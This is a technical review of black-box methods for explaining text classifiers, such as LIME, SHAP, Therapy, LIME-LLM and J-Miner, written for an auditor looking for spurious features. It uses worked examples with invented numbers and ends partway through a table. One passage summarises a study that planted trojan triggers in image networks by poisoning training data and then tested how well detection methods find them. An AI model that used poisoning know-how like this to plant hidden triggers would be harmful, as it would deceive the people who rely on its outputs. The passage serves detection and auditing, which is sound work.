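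The invented weights used earlier are 3.0 for "great", 1.2 for "Spielberg", −1.0 for "boring" and 0 for every other word. If each word has the value 1, the sentence "A great cast in a boring Spielberg film" gives z = 3.2 and a positive probability of 0.96. Only three words have nonzero weights, so there are eight versions of the sentence to query, one for each combination of these words.

| Words kept | z | Positive probability | Weight in LIME |
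|---|---|---|---|
| great, boring, Spielberg | 3.2 | 0.96 | 1 |
| great, Spielberg | 4.2 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| great, boring | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| boring, Spielberg | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| great | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Spielberg | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| boring | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| none | 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

**LIME** fits a linear model to these probabilities, and versions closer to the original count for more. *Why Should I Trust You?* sets the weight of a version to exp(−d² / σ²), where d is its distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls. The table uses σ = 0.5 and cosine distance, which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no words in common. The weighted fit gives

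D ≈ 0.51 + 0.42 × great + 0.14 × Spielberg − 0.11 × boring

where a word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is masked. The three coefficients are the explanation.

Each additional word doubles the number of versions, so for longer texts LIME runs the classifier on only a random sample of them. It also limits the explanation to a fixed number of words. *Why Should I Trust You?* reports timings for 5,000 versions per text. Because the sample is random, two runs on the same text can give different scores. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME's many variants, emphasizes those meant to make it more stable and robust.

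**SHAP** borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the words to the sentence one at a time, records how much each one changes the probability, and averages over all possible orders. The score of word i is

φ_i = Σ (|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!) × (D(S and i) − D(S))

where M is the number of words, S runs over all subsets of the other words, and D(S) is the probability when only the words in S are present. With three words there are six orders. "Spielberg" comes first in two of them and raises the probability by 0.27. In one order it follows only "great" and adds 0.03, and in another it follows only "boring" and adds 0.28. It comes last in the remaining two and adds 0.08. The average is (2 × 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.28 + 2 × 0.08) / 6 = 0.17. "Great" gets 0.43 and "boring" −0.13.

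Apart from rounding, the three scores add up to 0.46, the difference between the classifier's output for the full sentence (0.96) and its output with all three words removed (0.50). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They prove that these are the only additive scores that have it and also meet two other conditions. Absent features must get a score of zero, and a word's score can't fall if the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context. LIME doesn't guarantee local accuracy, and in the example its model predicts 0.957 for the full sentence instead of 0.961.

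LIME and SHAP are closely related, since Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression yields the SHAP scores if the samples are given different weights. For a three-word text, the versions that keep one or two words all get the same weight, and the regression model must match the classifier's output exactly on the full and empty versions.

In both methods, a word's score depends on the rest of the text. "Spielberg" gets a SHAP score of 0.27 in "a Spielberg film", 0.15 in "a great Spielberg film" and 0.17 in the longer sentence. The classifier gives the name the same weight each time, but the name adds less to the probability when other words have already pushed it close to 1. Explaining z instead of the probability would give "Spielberg" a score of 1.2 in all three texts.

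For linear models, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP score as the feature's weight times the difference between its value in this text and its average value, provided that the features are independent. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that LIME gives meaningful explanations of linear models when it uses many masked versions of the text. A linear glass-box classifier is therefore an easy case for LIME and SHAP as well as for Therapy. It is also easy because masking turns the sentence into fragments like "A cast in a film", which could make a neural network's predictions unreliable but not those of a classifier that only counts words.

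### Pooling local scores into a global list

Chaffin and Delaunay ran LIME and SHAP on 500 texts from each dataset's test set. For LIME, they kept the 35 most important words of each text and merged the results, which gave 4,592 different words for the Amazon reviews and 5,770 for the news articles. For SHAP, they kept the 10,000 most important words per dataset. The LIME lists draw on at most 500 × 35 = 17,500 scores per dataset, so each word on the Amazon list has scores from at most about 3.8 texts on average.

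The paper doesn't explain how several scores for the same word were merged, and the method can change the word ranking. Suppose that "people" scores 0.01 in each of 100 reviews and "Spielberg" scores 0.17 in each of three. Adding the scores puts "people" first, with 1.0 against 0.51. Averaging them puts "Spielberg" far ahead, but its average comes from only three reviews. If each new score replaced the previous one, the ranking would depend on the order of the reviews.

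LIME has its own pooling method, submodular pick, for people who have time to read only a few explanations. It selects texts whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible without repeating one another. Suppose one review's explanation contains "great", "love" and "fun", a second contains "great" and "love", and a third contains "Spielberg" and "bad". Someone who can read two explanations should get the first and the third, because the second adds no new words to the first. "Submodular" refers to these diminishing returns. Chaffin and Delaunay describe the method but seem not to have used it, since they merged all 500 explanations.

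Pooling takes fewer queries than tree search. At 5,000 queries per text, explaining 500 texts takes 2.5 million, about a twelfth of what Therapy would need for two classes of 98-token reviews. That can still be slow with a large classifier. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) trains a small network to predict LIME or SHAP scores, so that explaining a new sentence requires no masked versions. But the network takes as input the classifier's internal representations of the words, which the streaming service's auditor can't see.

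### Results on the two glass-box classifiers

Chaffin and Delaunay compared the pooled lists with the known weights, using the same three tests as for Therapy. To imitate an auditor who lacks suitable texts, they also ran LIME and SHAP on the wrong dataset, explaining the review classifier with news articles and the news classifier with reviews. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Class | SHAP, right texts | LIME, right texts | Therapy, no texts | SHAP, wrong texts | LIME, wrong texts |
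|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, positive | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Amazon, negative | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| News, world | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.27 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| News, sports | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| News, business | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| News, science and technology | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

SHAP has the highest correlation in every class when it uses the right texts. LIME and SHAP both fall below Therapy in every class when they use the wrong texts, although LIME trails by only 0.01 on science and technology.

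Chaffin and Delaunay conclude that LIME and SHAP fail without suitable texts. The figures support this for SHAP on both datasets, but for LIME only on the reviews, where its average drops from 0.54 to 0.20. On the news classifier, LIME averages 0.16 with news articles and 0.15 with product reviews, and the reviews gave the better result for two of the four topics, so its low scores on news must have another cause. News articles are longer, so the limit of 35 words per text cuts off more of each explanation, and the merging may have made the results worse still.

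LIME did better in the other two tests. In precision and recall, Therapy did worse than both LIME and SHAP on both datasets, except that its recall beat LIME's on news. In the replacement test, Therapy was about level with them on Amazon and significantly worse than both on news. So LIME's news list contained many of the right words, but in almost random order. That may be good enough for an auditor who plans to check every word. With the wrong texts, LIME and SHAP again fell behind Therapy in both tests. Their recall stopped rising as the list grew longer, because their lists can't include words that are missing from the texts.

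### How many words the correlations cover

The correlations in the table may not be comparable, because they seem to cover different numbers of words. Chaffin and Delaunay don't give these numbers, but they report a p-value for each correlation, and the two together roughly determine the number of words n. The usual test computes

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

and looks up the p-value that belongs to t. For SHAP on world news, ρ is 0.47 and the reported p-value is 0.00062. With n = 50, t is 3.69 and the p-value about 0.0006, which fits. With n = 350, t would be 9.9 and the p-value about 10⁻²⁰. For Therapy on the same topic, ρ is 0.27 and the reported p-value is 0.00000016. Fifty words would give a p-value of 0.06, and it takes about 365 words to get the reported one.

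The same calculation gives about 50 words for LIME and SHAP in every class, with both the right and the wrong texts, compared with the 110 to 370 for Therapy. If LIME and SHAP had been scored on whichever important words they found, the count would vary between classes, so a constant 50 looks like a deliberate limit. This is an inference from rounded figures, and the instructions published with the code don't give the number of words used in each correlation. The code includes both glass-box classifiers, so anyone can count the words with a weight above 1 and recompute all the correlations on the same set.

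It is hard to tell which side benefits. If the 50 words have the largest weights, they may be easier to rank because their weights lie further apart. But leaving out the weaker words also removes the easy comparisons between strong and weak words.

Scores based on fewer words are also less certain. SHAP's 0.47 on world news has a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.66, compared with 0.17 to 0.36 for Therapy's 0.27. SHAP's overall lead is probably not due to chance, since it is ahead in all six classes and by about four standard errors on negative reviews. Therapy's lead over LIME on news is less certain, because the gap is at most 1.5 standard errors on any topic.

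### News articles as a stand-in for missing data

An auditor without the private messages would use public film reviews, not news articles. Chaffin and Delaunay test only the best case, where the texts come from the test set of the classifier's own dataset, and a case close to the worst, where they come from the wrong dataset. Most real audits would fall in between, such as using restaurant reviews to explain the Amazon classifier.

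The test is meant to remove an unfair advantage. Texts from the right test set almost certainly contain the features the classifier learned, and a real auditor can't count on having such texts. But replacing them with news articles puts LIME and SHAP at a disadvantage to Therapy. Therapy's language model, OPT-125m, generates general web text full of complaints and recommendations, whereas news articles contain hardly any. The unguided baseline, which used the same language model, also beat both methods on the review classifier, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.31.

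The comparison also changes both where the texts come from and how the method extracts words from them. Running SHAP on OPT-125m's unguided texts would separate the two effects. If SHAP reached 0.6 on those texts, Therapy's advantage in the test with wrong texts would come entirely from the language model.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

A high correlation with known weights doesn't guarantee that a method will reveal an unexpected shortcut. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes a case in which LIME revealed one. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of test messages. LIME's explanation of a single message listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are message-header words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. In further experiments, people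 without machine learning expertise used LIME's explanations to choose the better of two classifiers and to improve a faulty one.

This shortcut was common, which made it easy to find. Ten randomly chosen messages have a 92% chance of including at least one with "Posting". If a director's name occurs in one review out of 200, the auditor would have to explain 500 reviews to have the same chance of seeing it.

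Image classifiers provide a more systematic test. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a neural network, which are hidden rules that make it give a wrong label when the input contains a trigger. Four triggers were small patches pasted onto the image, such as a smiley that made the network label any picture a bullfrog. Four were visual styles, such as jaguar fur, and four were everyday objects. For example, a fork in the picture made the network more likely to label it a cicada. The researchers planted the rules by altering a small share of the training images, one in 3,000 for each patch or style.

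They tested two groups of methods.

- **Attribution.** Sixteen methods, among them LIME and two ways of estimating SHAP scores, received images that contained the patches. The measure was how well the pixels they highlighted matched the position of the patch. The comparison was an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and ignores the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in the output, consistently beat it. LIME was modestly better than the edge detector on average.
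- **Feature synthesis.** Nine methods, seven existing and two new, produced images of possible triggers without seeing any examples. For each method, 100 people looked at the results and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no method helped people to succeed more than 50% of the time. None of them worked for the style triggers.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the best of these results was 49% and that one entry set a new record. Two of the five entries also identified all four triggers that the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. But both relied on comparisons with a network that had no trojans, and the streaming service's auditor has no clean copy of the classifier.

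Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods achieve more with less information, since attribution methods struggled even when given images that contained the triggers. However, the two groups of methods were tested differently, so their scores can't be compared directly. Matching pixels is also a demanding standard with no real equivalent in text, where the units are whole words. Deleting a trigger word should change a text classifier's score sharply, and LIME would then rank the word near the top. Occlusion, the best of the attribution methods, is the closest equivalent to deleting words. The synthesis methods don't transfer well to text either. Most of them adjust an image step by step using the network's gradients, but words can't be adjusted gradually, and a black-box auditor has no access to gradients.

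The comparison of data requirements does carry over to Therapy. Every attribution method in this test needed an image with the trigger in it, which the researchers had to supply. The synthesis methods needed no such example, and neither does Therapy. Real shortcuts may be harder to find than these trojans, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the label.

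### Fluent variants instead of masked words

LIME has changed since the version that Chaffin and Delaunay tested. One line of work replaces the masked fragments with readable sentences, on the grounds that a neural classifier's scores for broken text are a poor guide to how it treats normal text. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2024) compared several such methods with LIME on Amazon reviews. For a BERT classifier, LIME's surrogate had 87% fidelity, against 93% for the paper's own method, XPROB. Changing the words that XPROB identified lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.35 for LIME. Part of that gain arises because XPROB can also suggest words to insert, while LIME can only score words already in the text.

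Cai and colleagues also object to using a neural text generator for this purpose, because it explains one black box with another. The objection applies to Therapy too, since nobody can fully explain why OPT-125m writes what it does. XPROB avoids the problem by editing real texts according to simple word counts, but those counts came from 20,000 unlabelled reviews, which an auditor without data doesn't have.

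*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a large language model to fill the gaps. Its procedure for one text is as follows.

1. Choose which words to keep and which to replace.
2. Have the language model fill the gaps while leaving the other words exactly as they are. Half the variants are supposed to keep the label and the other half to change it.
3. Query the classifier with each variant, 20 in total.
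4. Fit a weighted linear model as in LIME, using only whether each original word is still there.

The method differs from LLiMe mainly in that it changes only the chosen words. LLiMe, an earlier method, has the language model paraphrase the whole text, which changes many things at once and makes it hard to tell which change affected the score.

The test used 150 short texts and three BERT classifiers. People marked the words that justified each label. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one. Guessing would give 0.5. Integrated Gradients needs access to the classifier's internals.

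| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| LLiMe | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

LIME-LLM comes first in all three columns, but LIME's scores look odd. Mihaila and colleagues argue that broken sentences carry no signal for a grammar classifier. If so, LIME should score about 0.5 on grammar, not 0.26. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.74 on grammar and 0.66 on hate speech, both better than LIME-LLM. The cause must be systematic, perhaps the way the evaluation treats words with negative scores. Until somebody explains it, the reported improvements of 34% to 135% over LIME are not reliable.

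For an auditor, the bigger problem is that the marked words show what people consider a good reason for the label, which may not be what the classifier uses. The test also left out every text the classifier got wrong, where a shortcut would be most likely to show.

Filling gaps also changes what a word's score means. In the earlier example, deleting "boring" raises z by 1.0. If the language model instead replaces it with "great" in a sentence that doesn't already contain that word, z rises by 4.0, and the linear model assigns the whole change to the absence of "boring". The variants designed to change the label make such replacements especially likely.

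LIME-LLM has an advantage for an auditor who pays per query. At 20 queries per text, explaining 500 reviews takes 10,000 queries instead of 2.5 million. But for a 98-token review, 20 variants give the linear model fewer data points than words to score. Mihaila and colleagues tested only short texts and describe longer ones as an open problem.

### LIME or SHAP on generated texts

At the end of their paper, Chaffin and Delaunay suggest generating texts as Therapy does, but using LIME or SHAP instead of the logistic regression to extract the important words. They didn't test this idea, which would keep Therapy's independence from input data and could remove some of its errors.

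The regression can give weight to words that merely accompany a real feature, such as "warranty" when the classifier only reacts to "refund". SHAP would query the classifier with and without "warranty", find no difference and give the word a score of zero, even if the two words always occur together in the generated texts. Its scores would also come directly from the classifier, which avoids the exaggerated weights that tree search can cause in the regression.

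The combination could even need fewer queries than Therapy alone. Tree search for 500 reviews takes about 2.5 million queries, and explaining them with 5,000 masked versions each takes another 2.5 million. The total is about a sixth of the 29 million that Therapy needs for its usual 6,000 reviews. Using unguided texts would avoid nearly all of the tree search queries.

One difficulty is that Therapy is designed to find texts with extreme scores. Suppose a review contains "great", "love", "fun" and "Spielberg", with weights of 3.0, 2.5, 1.4 and 1.2. Deleting "Spielberg" lowers the positive probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9990. This would affect LIME more than SHAP, because LIME gives the most weight to versions that are close to the full text. As in the first example, explaining z instead of the probability would avoid the problem. Using unguided texts with middling scores would also help.

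Words that the language model never produces would still be missing. More would be missing with 500 texts than with 6,000, so reducing the number of queries this way would lose rare features. The auditor could use the 6,000 texts to find candidate words and run SHAP only on texts that contain them.

### Which method for which data

The table matches methods to what an auditor has. The combinations with generated texts are suggestions that still need testing.

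| What the auditor has | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from the classifier's own dataset | SHAP, pooled over several hundred texts | Misses features that are absent from those texts |
| Texts from a similar source | SHAP on those texts, plus generated texts for missing words | No published test of this case against Therapy |
| No suitable texts, cheap queries | Therapy, or SHAP on its generated texts | Finds only words that the language model produces |
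| No suitable texts, expensive queries | Unguided texts with a regression | Few examples of rare classes |
| One disputed decision | SHAP or LIME on that text | Says little about other texts |
| One disputed decision, neural classifier, expensive queries | LIME-LLM | Scores depend on the replacement words |
| Labels but no scores | Unguided texts with a regression, or LIME fitted to the labels | Misses changes too small to flip the label |
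| The weights of a linear classifier | Reading the weights | Doesn't show how often each word occurs |

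## Decision rules that single words cannot express

The glass-box classifiers were linear, but a neural classifier can learn decision rules that no set of single-word weights can reproduce, the simplest example being negation.

### Four short reviews

Suppose a classifier labels four short reviews the way a person would. The third column gives invented counts for 1,000 texts that a language model writes without guidance. The last column comes from an unpenalized regression over single words, fitted to the classifier's labels for these texts.

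| Review | Classifier's label | Texts out of 1,000 | Positive probability in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | positive | 500 | 0.90 |
| "bad" | negative | 300 | 0.16 |
| "not good" | negative | 150 | 0.33 |
| "not bad" | positive | 50 | 0.01 |

No set of weights can produce all four labels. The first two require "good" to have a higher weight than "bad", but the last two require the opposite because "not" adds the same amount to both reviews.

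The regression classifies three of the four reviews correctly but predicts with near certainty that the rarest, "not bad", is negative. "Not" receives a weight of −2.9, so an auditor would conclude that the classifier treats it as a sign of a bad review. If the language model wrote all four reviews equally often, every weight would be zero for the same classifier, and none of the three words would seem to matter.

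SHAP detects the negation in each text, but pooling the scores across texts can lose it. Suppose the classifier outputs +1 for a positive review, −1 for a negative one, and 0 for a text with neither "good" nor "bad". SHAP then gives "not" a score of +1 in "not bad" and −1 in "not good", so its average score is zero.

The problem also occurs with real data. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) mentions an earlier study in which the word "problems" predicted positive sentiment, probably because of phrases such as "no problems", which a list of single words doesn't show.

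### Adding word pairs

The usual remedy is to give pairs of neighbouring words their own weights. With +1 for "good", −1 for "bad", 0 for "not", −2 for the pair "not good" and +2 for the pair "not bad", the four reviews score 1, −1, −1 and 1, which matches the labels. Chaffin and Delaunay compare Therapy's explanations to those of a regression over n-grams (sequences of n words), so pairs would fit the method, although their published lists contain only single words. An auditor who adds pairs should not filter out stop words, because scikit-learn removes them before forming pairs and its English list includes "not", so "not bad" would become "bad".

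Pairs make the regression much larger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million ordered pairs, while 6,000 generated reviews of 98 tokens contain at most 582,000. Most pairs therefore never occur, and many of the others occur only once or twice, so the penalty shrinks their weights to almost zero. The list also becomes harder to read, because the auditor has to add up several weights to find the effect of one phrase. In the example, "not bad" has a weight of +2 but a net effect of only +1.

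Some negations would still be missing. "Not a bad film" needs a sequence of three words, and "I wouldn't call it bad" needs a longer one. The auditor could instead record every pair of words that occurs anywhere in the same review, but a review with 70 different words has 2,415 such pairs, and few of them mean anything.

### Measuring fidelity on fresh texts

An auditor doesn't know beforehand whether the classifier's rule involves negation, but low fidelity is a warning sign that single words are not enough. Chaffin and Delaunay don't report Therapy's fidelity, but it is easy to measure. For a review classifier with two classes, the auditor could hold out 500 of the 3,000 guided texts per class from the fit, generate 1,000 unguided texts, and ask the classifier to label all 2,000. At a fidelity of 90%, the margin of error for each kind of text is about two percentage points.

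Testing only on guided texts would overestimate the surrogate's fidelity because these texts are stereotypical. If the classifier scores "good" slightly higher than "not bad", a search for positive texts will return "good" nearly every time, and the surrogate will agree with the classifier on all of these. On the unguided texts in the table, the surrogate's fidelity is 95%, even though it gets every "not bad" wrong. For comparison, a surrogate that always answers "positive" has a fidelity of 55%.

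The auditor should therefore read the texts on which the two models disagree. In the example, all 50 contain "not bad". In a real audit they would be more mixed, and the auditor should start with those where the classifier is very confident, because a disagreement over a borderline text means little. The auditor can then refit the surrogate with word pairs. If its fidelity on the fresh texts rises, short phrases account for part of the disagreement. If it doesn't, the classifier may depend on longer phrases or on the meaning of whole sentences, or there may be too few texts to estimate the pairs' weights.

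High fidelity is less informative than low fidelity, because it doesn't rule out mix-ups like the one between "refund" and "warranty".

### Sixteen variables from inside a classifier

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, measured how much of a modern classifier's behaviour a short word list can reproduce. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, separately for each of nine classification tasks. They then imitated each classifier with two kinds of rule. One kind uses the words in the text, and the other, built with their J-Miner method, uses variables from the model's internal states.

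1. While the classifier processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token in every layer of the network. A technique called the Jacobian lens converts these numbers into a score for each word in the vocabulary. J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring words per token in each of the last ten layers.
2. Each word found this way becomes a yes/no variable, which is on if the word came up anywhere in the text. J-Miner drops the names of the labels, words from the prompt, and words that come up in fewer than 3% of the texts.
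3. It ranks the variables by how much more often they are on in one class than in the other, going by the classifier's own labels, and keeps the top 16.
4. It fits a regression over these variables to the classifier's labels.

For the comparison, Gao and colleagues followed the same procedure with variables that record which words the text contains.

One text, "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", switches on the variables "amazing", "bad" and "worse", although of these words it contains only "bad". "Soooo" switches on "amazing", which counts in favour of a positive label, but the other two variables outweigh it.

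The table shows the fidelity, in percent, of both rules on the six two-class tasks. The second column is for a rule that always gives the more common label.

| Task | Most common label | 16 words | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 50.0 | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 56.2 | 62.3 | 84.3 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 78.7 | 95.3 |
| Film reviews | 52.2 | 69.8 | 89.5 |
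| Toxic comments | 57.2 | 61.0 | 90.5 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 54.8 | 66.3 | 75.0 |

Doubling the number of words doesn't close the gap. On the first five tasks, rules based on 32 words match 74.6% of the classifier's decisions on average, compared with 91.6% for rules based on 16 internal variables and 80.4% for rules based on just one. Gao and colleagues left sarcasm out of this comparison because only 24 words passed the 3% threshold. Internal variables also did better for five other language models on four of the tasks, by 11 to 36 points.

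Both rules are weighted sums, so the advantage comes from the variables rather than from a more complicated way of combining them. J-Miner can also combine variables with "and", "or" and "not", but these rules, limited to five variables, had an average fidelity of 86% on the six tasks, compared with 89% for the weighted sum.

The variables do better because they cover many different wordings. The text contained the word itself in only 9.8% of cases where a variable was on, and leaving out those cases hardly changed the fidelity. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" came from the words "dark" and "shameless". When Gao and colleagues deleted both, the classifier changed its label to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" made no difference. Other cases were less clear, and deleting the words that the rule pointed to moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction in 51% to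 74% of texts, depending on the task. That was on average 12 percentage points more often than deleting random words.

Adding word pairs to the regression would solve only part of the problem. An auditor could add "not bad", but if a classifier recognises hostility in hundreds of wordings, the regression would need a weight for each. A list of 20 words is likely to summarise such a classifier poorly unless the task has telltale words, as spam detection does.

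Explanations built on words could exceed these figures. Therapy's regression can use thousands of words, and with 32 words the rule for spam already reached 94.0%. A regression over all the words would probably narrow the gap on the other tasks too, but it would be far too long to read, and Gao and colleagues didn't test one.

The two kinds of rules also differ on the 281 texts in the six test sets that the classifier got wrong, where a spurious feature is most likely to matter. The rules over internal variables gave the same wrong label as the classifier for 66.2% of these texts, and the rules over 16 words did so for 50.9%. An auditor who relied on the internal variables would still fail to reproduce about a third of the mistakes.

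J-Miner needs the classifier's internal states and a collection of input texts (between 1,194 and 2,400 for these six tasks). The streaming service's auditor has neither. Generated texts might replace the collection, but the service would still have to provide the internal states or run J-Miner itself.

Gao and colleagues also trained a small separate model to predict the 16 variables from a text, so that the rule can run without the classifier. Adding the classifier's output probabilities to the training raised average fidelity, the rule's rate of agreement with the classifier, from 91.1% to 93.3%. But the model then predicted the variables less accurately, which made the rule's explanations worse.

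### Trees, patterns and example sentences

An auditor without internal access has to find a better description in the generated texts. One option is a small decision tree, which could check whether a text contains "not" and then whether it contains "bad". These two tests are enough to label all four reviews correctly. However, the usual algorithm builds a tree by choosing the test that best separates the classes at each step. If the four reviews are equally common, neither test separates the classes at all on its own, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing either one first. Trying every small tree avoids this problem, but it is practical only with a short list of candidate words.

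Decision rules can be built from units other than words. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose patterns as small programs that answer yes or no for any text. *Learning to Explain* (2025) builds its surrogate from typical sentences, which would preserve a phrase like "not a bad film". *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) describes a way to find plain-language concepts that predict a chosen variable in a large set of texts. In an audit, that variable would be the classifier's label.

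### Asking a language model how two sets of texts differ

The auditor could also show a language model some texts from each class and ask what distinguishes them. A fluent answer may be wrong, so the auditor needs to test it on texts the model has not seen. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, developed such a procedure to compare a language model before and after a modification.

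1. Give both versions the same prompts, grouped by topic, and set some of the answers aside.
2. For each topic, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe the difference in words.
3. Give this description to another language model together with one of the unseen answers, without revealing which version wrote it. The language model rates from 0 to 100 which version the answer fits better.
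4. Keep the description if the ratings separate the two versions better than chance. The threshold takes into account how many descriptions there are, so that only about 5% of those kept should be false discoveries.

Pope and colleagues tested this by instructing one copy of a language model to adopt a persona. They used 36 personas, with four runs for each, and compared the copies' answers on 35 other topics. In every run, at least one description that passed the test identified the persona, and on average 65% of the topics produced such a description. When they compared a model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions based on questions about personality and values passed. With prompts about factual topics, 10 of 50 passed, although the differences were small. So the procedure rarely reports differences that aren't there, but what it finds depends on the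 prompts.

A description can pass the test without identifying the cause. Descriptions that failed to identify the persona separated the two versions almost as well as those that did. The probability of rating an answer from the right version higher was 0.90 when the description missed the persona and 0.96 when it identified it. Pope and colleagues also point out that a description often combines several differences, since each one helps to tell the versions apart.

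For the film review classifier, the most successful description would probably be that the positive texts praise the film, which is true but useless to an auditor. Starting the texts for both classes with the same openings would at least remove differences in topic. The auditor would learn more by comparing two groups of similar texts, those on which the surrogate and the classifier disagree and those on which they agree. Given the 50 reviews that read "not bad" and the 300 that read "bad", a language model should easily detect the negation. Each description cost about nine cents in Pope and colleagues' experiments, so the auditor could afford many such comparisons.

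Qu, Guo and Wang started from a word list, as an auditor using Therapy could. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones and selected 30 words that were predictive in all ten training runs. Four language models then suggested explanations for these words, giving nine patterns in total. For example, "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review, and the suggested explanation was that fake reviews tend to mention prominent places and brand names.

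To test the patterns, Qu and colleagues had the same language models classify the reviews with and without them. The patterns raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.48 to 0.55. The original regression scored 0.88, so either the patterns failed to capture most of what it had learned, or the language models could not apply them. However, the patterns carried over to hotels in other cities better than the individual words did. They were also more useful than patterns that a language model derived from 60 example reviews, which suggests that a word list is a good starting point even if it is a poor explanation by itself.

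This test shows only that the patterns help identify fake reviews. An auditor would have to check whether the patterns predict the classifier's labels, including the wrong ones.

### From generated images to a written report

DEXTER generates inputs and uses them to write an explanation of a classifier, though for images rather than text. Carnemolla and colleagues use a language model to fill in the blanks in a prompt for an image generator, and adjust its word choices until the resulting images strongly activate the chosen class. This takes about ten minutes per class. A second language model then captions 50 of the images and uses the captions to write a report on the classifier's likely biases.

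The main test used classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. Carnemolla and colleagues trained one on balanced data and one on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older group. They compared DEXTER's reports with reports that the same language model wrote from captions of the training images. The average similarity was 0.90, where 1 means the same content. People who knew about the biases in the data rated the reports 4.01 out of 5 on average.

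The similarity score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Two reports about the faces of young people will resemble each other anyway, and the paper doesn't give the similarity between reports on the biased and the balanced classifier. Carnemolla and colleagues also ran a more convincing check, in which they added the most prominent visual feature from each report to the image prompt. The classifier's activation increased, so the feature influenced the classifier rather than being invented by the language model.

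The words that DEXTER found also helped improve a classifier that recognises blond hair in photos of celebrities. The classifier's accuracy on the worst-recognised group was 47.7% with ordinary training and 91.3% after retraining with the help of DEXTER's words. The best competing method, which finds its words in the data, reached 90.4%. The retraining itself still required the original photos.

The first part of DEXTER needs the classifier's gradients, so the streaming service's auditor couldn't use it even if it worked on text. Therapy's tree search could replace it, and the texts would need no captions. The auditor could first try this on two classifiers, one with a planted bias and one without, to see whether the language model writes different reports for them.

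## Finding spurious features and checking that the classifier uses them

A word list alone can only lead an auditor to suspect that a feature is spurious. "Years" and "family" are among Therapy's top words for positive Amazon reviews, although neither is a word of praise. Such a word can appear on the list for three reasons.

- **The classifier relies on it, although it is not a reason for the label.** Satisfied customers may have mentioned their families more often in the training data.
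- **The language model tends to write it beside a feature that the classifier does use.** If OPT-125m often writes "my family loves it", the classifier may respond only to "loves".
- **It belongs to the task after all.** A customer who writes that a kettle has lasted for years is praising it.

Chaffin and Delaunay present Therapy partly as a way to find hidden biases, and they mention chatbots with religious and gender biases as a reason for explaining models. But they report no test of planting a bias and then looking for it in the word list. They also don't discuss the odd words in their lists, although they could have looked up the true weights.

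### Testing one word by editing texts

An auditor who can't read the weights can test a suspicious word in four steps.

1. Have the language model write texts without guidance, and compare the average score of those that contain the word with the average of the rest. If the scores hardly differ, the tree search may have exaggerated a tiny difference.
2. Edit the texts that contain the word in two ways. In one version, delete the word. In the other, rewrite the passage so that it expresses the same opinion without the word.
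3. Query the classifier before and after each edit. The change is Δ = D(c | edited text) − D(c | original text). With n texts and a standard deviation s, the mean change has a 95% interval of about ±2 × s / √n.
4. Repeat the test on fresh texts for every word that moved the score. If the classifier ignores all of 20 tested words, there is still a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 intervals will exclude zero.

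Unguided texts are better for this than guided ones, whose scores are often too extreme for one word to make a difference.

Suppose the streaming service's auditor tests three words on 100 unguided reviews each. The numbers are invented, and the brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Word | Score of texts with the word, relative to the rest | Mean change after deletion | Mean change after rewriting |
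|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | +0.15 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.09) | −0.11 (−0.14 to −0.08) |
| family | +0.14 | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.02) |
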